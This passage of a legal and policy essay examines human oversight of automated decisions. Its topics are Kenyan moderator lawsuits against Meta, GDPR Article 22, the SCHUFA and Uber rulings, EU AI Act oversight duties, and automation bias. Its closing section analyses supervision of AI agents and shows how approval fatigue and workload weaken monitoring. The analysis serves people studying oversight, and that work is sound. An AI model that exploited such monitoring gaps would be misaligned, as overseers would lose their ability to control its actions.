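Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. They work through a queue for a whole shift, so nobody disputes that they are working. Software now does much of the removal. When TikTok cut moderation jobs in Britain in August 2025, the company said that automation identified and took down more than 85% of the posts removed for breaking its rules. The figure doesn't measure how many posts the software wrongly passed, or how difficult or disturbing the remaining ones were.

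People still review posts that filters flag as doubtful and posts that filters pass but users report. In Koopman's terms they are deciders, who actively respond to each case the system sends them. Some also help build the systems they work with. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that a group in Kenya reviewed posts for Meta and also trained its AI on recordings from its smart glasses. Labour law doesn't require deciding whether a moderator's approval turns a filter's choice into a human decision.

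The work can disappear without AI taking it over. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that the outsourcing company Sama tried and failed to keep the contract. Sama was formally the workers' employer, but Meta's decision ended their jobs.

### Who employs them

Platforms often buy moderation from contractors such as Sama, which hire the moderators. Only the contractor then owes the moderators wages and a safe workplace, unless a court decides that the platform is also an employer or has its own duty to them. Waymo's use of "vendor partners" for its assistants in the Philippines raises the same issue.

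Two Kenyan lawsuits are testing Meta's position. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, lists allegations that include human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and the suppression of a union.

The second case began in 2023, after Sama stopped moderating for Meta and dismissed its moderators. They claim that the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Meta argued Kenya's labour court had no power over a foreign company that did not employ them. The court accepted the case in April 2023. A speaker quoted by Tech Policy Press said it did so because the work took place in Kenya.

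In an interim ruling in June 2023, before any trial, the labour court treated Meta as the moderators' primary employer because they did Meta's work, on Meta's technology and to Meta's standards. Settlement talks then failed, according to Hellerstein's *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023). Musambi (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction on 20 September 2024. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* reports 187 claimants, so the claim comes to about $8.6 million each.

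Neither case has produced a final judgment. The court postponed rulings in February 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and none appears to have followed. Thirty more moderators sued in August for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. In November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* (Ngugi, 2026) still described Meta's responsibility as an open question. It also reported that The Oversight Lab, a campaign group, wanted compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

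Foxglove, a non-profit that supports the moderators, believes that a finding against Meta could disrupt the outsourcing model worldwide, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta could reasonably reply that every customer sets standards for what it buys, and that this does not make it the employer of its suppliers' staff. The moderators could best answer with evidence of closer control, such as the software they had to use, the accuracy targets and the pace of the queue. Kenyan courts can also protect outsourced workers without deciding whether a customer like Meta is their employer. Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report a decision that lets these workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace.

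### Psychological injury

The Kenyan moderators have filed medical evidence. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports that they reviewed material such as child abuse and murders for eight to ten hours a day. The psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya examined 140 of them about a year after they stopped this work and found that many still had signs of post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*.

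No court has ruled on this evidence. It also comes from people who joined a lawsuit, so it can't show how common such illness is among moderators generally. It could still show that these people are ill, but Meta and Sama would then probably dispute what caused the illness or who had a duty to prevent it.

In the United States, Facebook settled a similar claim in 2020 for $52 million. The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators, who were also employed by contractors. Each was to receive at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis. Their lawyers argued that Facebook kept enough control over the work to owe them a duty of care even though it was not their employer. Because Facebook settled, no court decided whether it owed that duty or whether the work had caused the moderators' illnesses.

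In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona held that a content moderator's mental illness was a work accident, which brings better benefits than an ordinary illness. He worked for a contractor that moderated posts for Meta. The court had to decide only whether the job had made him ill.

### At work without being the operator

If one of Armour's guards had slept through an alarm, he would have failed at his job, but nobody would have said he ran the soap factory. A moderator who misses a violent video, or a supervisor who answers an alert late, is in much the same position. The employer may discipline them but must still pay them for the hours they worked.

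Employment status can still affect liability. Evidence that a company hired someone to wait for alarms helps prove that the person had a duty to respond, as the gatekeeper's job did in *R v Pittwood*. A company that classed standby as rest, and paid little or nothing for it, will find it harder to argue that the person should have been alert all night.

Even a proven lapse doesn't make the employee the operator of the system. A victim could usually claim against the employer under vicarious liability, and the employer also chose the software, the alert threshold and the number of people on duty. The employer can therefore owe its monitors wages, rest and protection from injury while being liable to everyone else for what the system does.

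## When a human reviewer counts as making an automated decision

European data protection law has to settle whether a content moderator who approves a filter's choice has made a decision, though labour law can leave the question open. Data protection law gives people extra rights against important decisions that software makes alone, and some of those rights don't apply if the company shows that a human took part. A company whose software suspends accounts therefore wants its reviewers' involvement to count, whereas Waymo had good reason to deny that its assistants passively monitor cars, since a duty to watch could make it liable.

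Classifying a decision as automated seldom puts the human reviewer at legal risk, because data protection duties fall mainly on the company. It matters most to the people affected by the decision, such as a driver who has lost an account or an applicant who cannot get a loan.

### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. The article describes a right, but *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruling known as *SCHUFA*, treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

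Exceptions apply only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 therefore doesn't apply when a human reviewer really decides whether to close a driver's account. If the reviewer only hears the driver's appeal afterwards, the review is a safeguard and the original decision is still automated.

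European data protection authorities have issued guidance on what counts as real human involvement. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the involvement must be more than symbolic, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### A credit score that settles the matter

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

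The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The court found that the automated decision happened when SCHUFA produced the score, so it did not need to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's application. A company therefore cannot rely simply on having a human at the end of the process. But the result depends on how often the bank follows the score. If its staff regularly lent to people with low scores after looking into their circumstances, it would be hard to say that the score played the "determining role" the court described. The ruling also applies less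 clearly where the software and the reviewer belong to the same company, since the gap in protection arose partly because SCHUFA and the bank were separate.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, eight months before *SCHUFA*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked directly at what human reviewers do. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes how software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision. Under Uber's protocols, they had to analyse other facts besides the software's information. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which covers the original trial, the two employees had to agree. The trial court accepted that humans were involved.

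The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam* reports that the court found the human part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its staff in Kraków had or how the staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted these three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the staff spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

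The remaining driver had attended a personal interview before Uber closed the account. That made it plausible that a human had really intervened, so the court did not treat this closure as solely automated.

Jacob Turner, a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, emphasises in an article for Fountain Court (2023) that the court rejected Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop". According to TaxiPoint, Uber replied that the court had failed to recognise its "meaningful human review". The dispute was largely about proof. The court found that Uber had not shown that its reviewers' work made a difference, but it did not find that they had never opened a file. A company with careful reviewers could lose for the same reason if it kept poor records.

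Three drivers won a right to information about how the decisions had been made. The court required Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and their general weight, and refused to let it withhold everything as a trade secret. In October 2023 another Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, and Uber was ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties (ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

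The driver who had the interview did not win this explanation, so under the Dutch approach a driver who speaks to a reviewer can end up with less information than one who was never called. Metikoš criticises the court for granting the right to an explanation only for solely automated decisions, because software can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for such information although the decision was not fully automated.

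### A fine for having no reviewer

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, this would be the second-largest GDPR fine so far. The complaint came from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

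The Uber case was simpler than the one about Kraków. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, says that Uber's system deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so it did not have to judge the quality of any review.

Uber's defence still relied on human review. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. It also told the Associated Press the policies had ended years ago, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Uber has appealed.

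If the fine stands, careful human review at the final stage will not excuse an earlier automated suspension. A driver blocked by software on Monday and reinstated by a human on Friday has still lost most of a week's income.

### Tests in Britain and California

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must read, but it lets ministers make regulations about which cases count as meaningful human involvement.

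California's 2025 privacy regulations are more specific. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the software's output, review and analyse that output along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. The regulations cover significant decisions about work, lending, housing, education and healthcare. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

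| Law | What the human must do | What follows if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Play more than a symbolic part, with authority and competence to change the decision | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| British law | Be meaningfully involved, taking account of profiling | The decision is usually lawful, but the person must be able to get information, respond, obtain human intervention and contest it |
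| Californian regulations | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result | The business must give notice and information, and usually a chance to opt out |

A token reviewer is therefore most valuable to a company in the EU, where failing the test can make the whole decision unlawful. In California, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides a proper appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, so it has a reason to spend money on appeals instead of pretending that a human made the original decision.

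The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its digital reform package. The new wording would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of describing a right not to be subject to them. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would reduce the incentive to claim human involvement but would not define involvement more clearly. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the change, and *Automated individual decision-making*, a page on the legal reference site EdLaw, lists the present article as still in force.

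### Laws that insist on a human

Two other EU laws require human involvement in particular decisions, so a company cannot avoid the rule by automating everything and accepting the consequences.

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may let software remove a post or suspend an account, but if the user complains, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Small platforms are generally exempt. "Supervision" seems looser than a requirement that a human decide each complaint. It might allow software to draft decisions which staff then check, though it is hard to see how a supervisor who never looks at individual complaints could satisfy the rule. Users who don't complain get no human review, so software makes most of the decisions, and moderators, whose working conditions are already in dispute, handle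 the complaints.

The Platform Work Directive is stricter. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, even if they are self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, give them the training and authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

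Under the directive, workers can demand an explanation of decisions that software made or supported, and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The driver whom Uber interviewed would still have the right to an explanation, because it also covers decisions that software only supported. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a worker generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company.

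### 400 suspensions in one shift

Suppose a delivery platform's software flags couriers for suspected fraud, and a reviewer must confirm or reject each suspension before it takes effect. A reviewer who decides 400 cases in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, or 63 if breaks take up an hour.

This looks bad for the company under every test. In California, the company would have to show that the reviewer could analyse the software's output and other relevant information in about a minute. In Britain, the software's heavy use of profiling would count against the company. A Dutch court would probably ask how often reviewers spoke to couriers, which at this pace would be almost never. Under the Platform Work Directive, the company would also have to send each courier written reasons, which the reviewer could hardly have written.

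But 72 seconds is only an average. Perhaps 380 of the cases are simple, such as a courier who claimed payment for deliveries while the phone's location never changed. If the reviewer checks each of those in 30 seconds, all 380 take three hours and ten minutes. The reviewer then has 14 and a half minutes for each of the other 20, which is enough to read a delivery history and perhaps phone the courier. A court could reasonably find real human involvement in all 400.

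Even a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case fails the Californian test if only a manager may overrule the software. A reviewer who sees only a risk score also fails, because they cannot tell from the score alone whether it is wrong.

The reviewer's past decisions would be better evidence than the time they spend on each case. If 5% of the flags are mistaken, 20 of the 400 couriers should keep their accounts. A reviewer who rejects 15 of those 20 suspensions has plainly affected the result, however quickly they work, while one who rejects none has missed every mistake. The company may not know its error rate, but it could mix in some flags it knows are mistaken and count how many the reviewer catches. Uber's case in Amsterdam lacked evidence of this kind.

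### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. It argues that the phrase reassures people without telling them what the human does or whether that helps. It also points out that a reviewer who is involved in name only can remove the GDPR's protection against automated decisions. The person then loses the protection designed for this situation, but the paper goes too far in suggesting that nothing is left, because the CJEU states that any processing of personal data must still be lawful, fair and accurate.

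Their evidence includes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Ben Green, a critic of government algorithms whom they quote, also makes the political objection that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed software and avoid responsibility for the harm it does. After the Tempe crash, Uber's representatives similarly said that avoiding the pedestrian had been Vasquez's job.

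The evidence on accuracy is less damaging to human review than it first appears. A person working with software can do worse than the software alone and still do better than an unaided person. Wilson and colleagues also report that where the AI did not outperform humans, the combination did better than either alone. Fraud detection may often be like this, because the software detects a pattern but not the reason for it. Two couriers who share a bank account could be one fraudster or a married couple, and a reviewer might find out which by phoning them.

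Human review has purposes besides accuracy. It lets the accused respond to a person, and it gives the company a chance to notice that the same rule keeps flagging innocent people. Reviewers do not have to judge typical cases better than the software to provide these benefits, but they do need time, information and permission to disagree. A company that will not give reviewers these would do less harm by admitting that its decisions are automated, because the people affected could then use their rights under Article 22.

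## Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, will require companies to arrange human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems and to give the people responsible training and authority. A reviewer who isn't allowed to disagree with the system would not meet this requirement. The Act places these duties on companies, so an employee does not become an AI system's operator merely by watching it work.

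### Who counts as an operator

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes.

An individual can be a deployer, but employees who follow an organisation's procedures under its control are not, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines interpret "authority" as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. The organisation also remains the deployer if contractors work under its responsibility and control, so it could not avoid its duties by outsourcing the monitoring. The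 guidelines don't bind courts, and they concern the practices the Act bans, but the definition of "deployer" they interpret also applies to the oversight duties.

A self-employed recruiter who buys a ranking tool and watches it work is a deployer, because the guidelines treat freelance work as professional. The recruiter becomes a deployer by deciding to use the tool. The status of an employee who uses an AI tool against company rules is less clear.

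### Which systems the duties cover

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and education.

Having a human involved does not take a system off the high-risk list. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission reasons in its draft guidance of May 2026 that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. Article 22 of the GDPR differs because real human involvement can put a decision outside its scope.

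The oversight duties don't apply directly to most of the vehicles and aircraft in the earlier cases. Motor vehicles and civil aviation are in a part of Annex I that leaves such requirements to each sector's laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move machinery into that part too.

### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 is a rule about design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

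- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

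Article 14 does not explicitly require continuous monitoring. An hourly check might be enough for one system and far too little for another. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a car that needs a person to monitor it constantly does not count as self-driving, but the EU AI Act allows high-risk systems whether or not they need constant monitoring.

The Act sets more specific requirements for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. National or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Having two people sign off without checking the match would not be enough, just as having two reviewers was not enough for Uber in Amsterdam.

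### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together, the two articles require the provider to supply a stop button and the deployer to give the overseer the authority to use it.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must immediately report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

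All these duties belong to the organisation, even though its employees carry them out. If an overseer notices a problem and the organisation has no procedure for suspending the system, the organisation has failed in its duty.

Article 26 sets no limit on the length of a shift or the number of systems one person may oversee. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures. An authority could still argue that someone overseeing twenty screens without breaks lacks "necessary support", but it could not cite a numerical limit in the Act.

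The 2026 amendment also weakened a separate training duty that covers all AI systems. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

### Who can be fined, and what employees still risk

A provider or deployer that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €10 million faces at most €300,000.

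The Act requires EU countries to set penalties for infringements by "operators". An employee who monitors an AI system poorly is not an operator, but is still subject to national law.

The employer can discipline or dismiss the employee, within the limits of employment law. Its right to recover its losses from the employee depends on the country. German courts generally spare an employee who was only slightly careless and divide the loss between employer and employee if the carelessness was ordinary. French employers can generally claim only if the employee meant to harm them. In France, an employee who stays within the limits of the job is usually not personally liable to the person harmed. In Germany, the victim can sue the employee, who can often make the employer cover some or all of the claim.

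Criminal liability is the more serious risk. If a hospital worker ignores an alarm from an AI system and a patient dies, a prosecutor could charge the worker with negligent homicide and argue that the job created a duty to act. Article 26 might make this easier to prove, because a company that complies will have recorded who was responsible for monitoring the system and what training they had. The same records could help the worker if they show that the company provided no training or required a manager's permission to stop the system.

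### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

Nobody yet has to comply with Articles 14 and 26. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union adopted an amendment that moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The amendment's stated reason is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

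Some systems will be exempt for longer, because a provider that has lawfully marketed one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but those for private companies have no final deadline. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, although software that stays the same for years will probably lose customers.

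Official guidance on oversight is also late. The Commission's May 2026 drafts cover only which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply was to follow. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and European standards bodies are drafting technical standards. Until the guidelines and standards appear, companies have to work out for themselves what "necessary" training means.

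### Why trained people accept wrong answers

Unlike the vigilance decrement, which develops over a long watch, automation bias can affect someone who is actively examining every case.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked, using standard categories. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

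| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results support Article 26's competence requirement, since the most experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions much better than the others. But when the system was wrong, even they were wrong more than half the time. A hospital that appointed experienced overseers and did nothing else would still miss many of the system's mistakes. The system's error rate in the experiment was high for a medical product, so the results are better evidence of how suggestions influence radiologists than of how often radiologists would be misled at work.

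### A duty split between two companies

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias badly. Only Article 14 mentions the bias, and it is addressed to providers. The psychological research they draw on attributes the bias to screen design, but also to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases someone reviews in a day.

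They fear that providers will treat a printed warning as enough to meet the duty. A person who knows about the bias may still have it, and a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. They would read Article 26's references to competence and support as obliging deployers to address the causes of the bias that deployers control. That reading is plausible, but no court has adopted it.

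Their other concern is enforcement. One mistaken approval rarely proves automation bias, since the person might have made the same mistake without the AI. An authority would need evidence from many decisions, or an expert to examine the working conditions and the timestamps in the logs. It might also have to establish what the right decision was, which is difficult when judging whether a hiring process was fair.

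They also note that Article 14 doesn't cover some systems that people may over-rely on. An Annex III system can avoid high-risk status, and therefore Article 14, if the provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks a completed human assessment and a person properly reviews any change.

The Act connects the provider and the deployer more closely than this criticism suggests. A provider can state in its instructions that nobody should review more than, say, 30 cases an hour, and the deployer must then follow those instructions. But providers have a commercial reason not to set a strict limit, because it makes their product more expensive to use and a competitor may leave it out.

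### The case for the Act's approach

Critics warn against expecting too much from oversight. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see it as a "panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours Ben Green's proposal to require an institution to justify and evaluate an AI system and submit it to democratic review.

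In addition to human oversight, the Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, data quality, record-keeping and risk management. Oversight under Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. A company cannot avoid the other requirements by having a person watch the system.

Starting with the provider also makes sense because one provider may supply thousands of employers, none of which can add a proper explanation or a safe stop procedure to software they didn't write. A flexible duty suits employers because they know their own staff and workload. A detailed rule about automation bias could be out of date within a few years and might push overseers to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier recognise that risk and suggest that lawmakers may have knowingly preferred some human error to letting software take over the decision.

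This defence is convincing about who should have the duties but less so about their content, because companies that cannot tell what is required will tend to do what is cheapest. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, which would help without writing one fixed method into law.

### Makers who keep control after the sale

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) partly fills that gap. It applies to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker is strictly liable for a defective product, although the victim must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too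 difficult.

Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps "control" of a product as long as it can supply software updates, either itself or through a third party. Such control doesn't require anyone to monitor the product or be able to intervene while it runs.

Keeping control of a product after selling it affects the maker's liability in two ways. A court can judge the product's safety as of the time it left the maker's control, which may be years after the sale. And a maker usually has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from software or an update within the maker's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

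Suppose a hospital buys an AI system in 2027 that monitors patients' heart rhythms. A year later, an update from the maker causes it to miss a dangerous rhythm. The nurse assigned to oversee the system misses the rhythm too, and a patient suffers brain damage. The maker cannot defend itself by showing that the system worked when sold, and the nurse's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. The maker may, however, be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. In Florida, by contrast, the jury in *Benavides* divided the fault, which left Tesla owing only a third of the compensation.

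### A recruiter and a ranking system

An employer uses AI software to rank applicants and invites the highest-ranked to interview. A recruiter watches the rankings and can change them. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the exception for low-risk systems does not apply because the software profiles people.

Laux and Ruschemeier give an example of what the recruiter might have to notice. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. Under the provider's instructions, no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the ratio is 75%, which is below the limit.

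The recruiter should look into this but does not have to conclude that the system discriminates, because selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the system had selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The provider's 80% figure does not settle the legal question either, because EU equality law does not depend on one fixed ratio.

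From December 2027, assuming the Act covers this version of the software, responsibility would fall as follows.

| | Recruiter | Employer | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role under the AI Act | Not an operator | Deployer | Provider |
| Oversight duty | None directly under the Act | Train, authorise and support the recruiter; monitor the system | Make the rankings understandable and possible to override |
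| Possible AI Act fine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other main risk | Discipline or dismissal | Discrimination claims from applicants | Claims from the employer under their contract |

The employer may discipline a recruiter who sees the larger disparity and says nothing. Its position is much worse if the recruiter reports the disparity and a manager orders them to keep using the rankings, because the employer then has reason to suspend the system and has denied the recruiter the authority that Article 26 requires.

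A woman whom the system wrongly rejected could bring a discrimination claim against the employer, whether or not the recruiter was careless. The Product Liability Directive would not normally help her. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or lost wages on their own. She might also have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recruiter accepted the rankings without really reviewing them. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an employer can meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still make a solely automated decision.

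## People who supervise AI agents

When an employer uses software to rank job applicants, a person still sends the interview invitations. An AI agent could send the invitations and reject everyone else before the recruiter opens the list. Legislators have written few rules for people who supervise agents, so courts will mostly have to apply the general law of negligence, employment and contracts.

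### Approving and interrupting

A person can supervise an agent by approving each step in advance, or by letting it run and interrupting if something goes wrong. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, has studied how people choose between the two. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026.

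Claude Code requests approval for each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns (the work between an instruction and the moment the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

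Anthropic infers that experienced users still monitor the agent but do so differently. That is plausible, though an interruption doesn't show that anyone was watching for danger. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

When a user switches from approving an agent's steps to monitoring them, the legal question changes. Approving a harmful step is an act, while failing to interrupt one is an omission. For an omission, a claimant has to show that the user had a duty to step in. In Koopman's terms, the user changes from a decider to a supervisor, who must notice problems unprompted.

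Approving every step doesn't guarantee attention either. Users approve 93% of permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but people who click "yes" that often tend to stop reading them. The programmer Simon Willison calls this "confirmation fatigue". He prefers Claude Code's "auto mode", in which software handles approvals, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses.

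People are also less involved in harder tasks. Across the agents that Anthropic's customers build, a human had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic used its own model to make these classifications, and the model had no access to checks that customers made later.

Few users then had to watch an agent work in silence for an hour. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes, although that cutoff had nearly doubled in three months. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These questions resemble a Level 3 car's request to intervene, but Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires a car to give its user enough time to respond, and no comparable rule requires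 an agent to ask before it does damage.

### One second for each action

Suppose one person watches 20 agents that each take three actions a minute. That makes 60 actions a minute, or 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. If it takes 30 seconds to understand an action, the person can check two out of every 60.

It would help if the agents paused only before irreversible actions. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the actions in its sample as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 20 agents would take about 230 irreversible actions in a shift, leaving the supervisor just over two minutes for each. But the software has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and deleting a file is irreversible only if nobody kept a copy.

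A court deciding whether the supervisor was careless will have to consider what a reasonable person could have done at the agents' pace. That is often very little, and the employer set the number of agents the supervisor had to watch. The EU AI Act's duty to give overseers "necessary support" would apply only if the agent were a high-risk system.

### Negligence and the British statement

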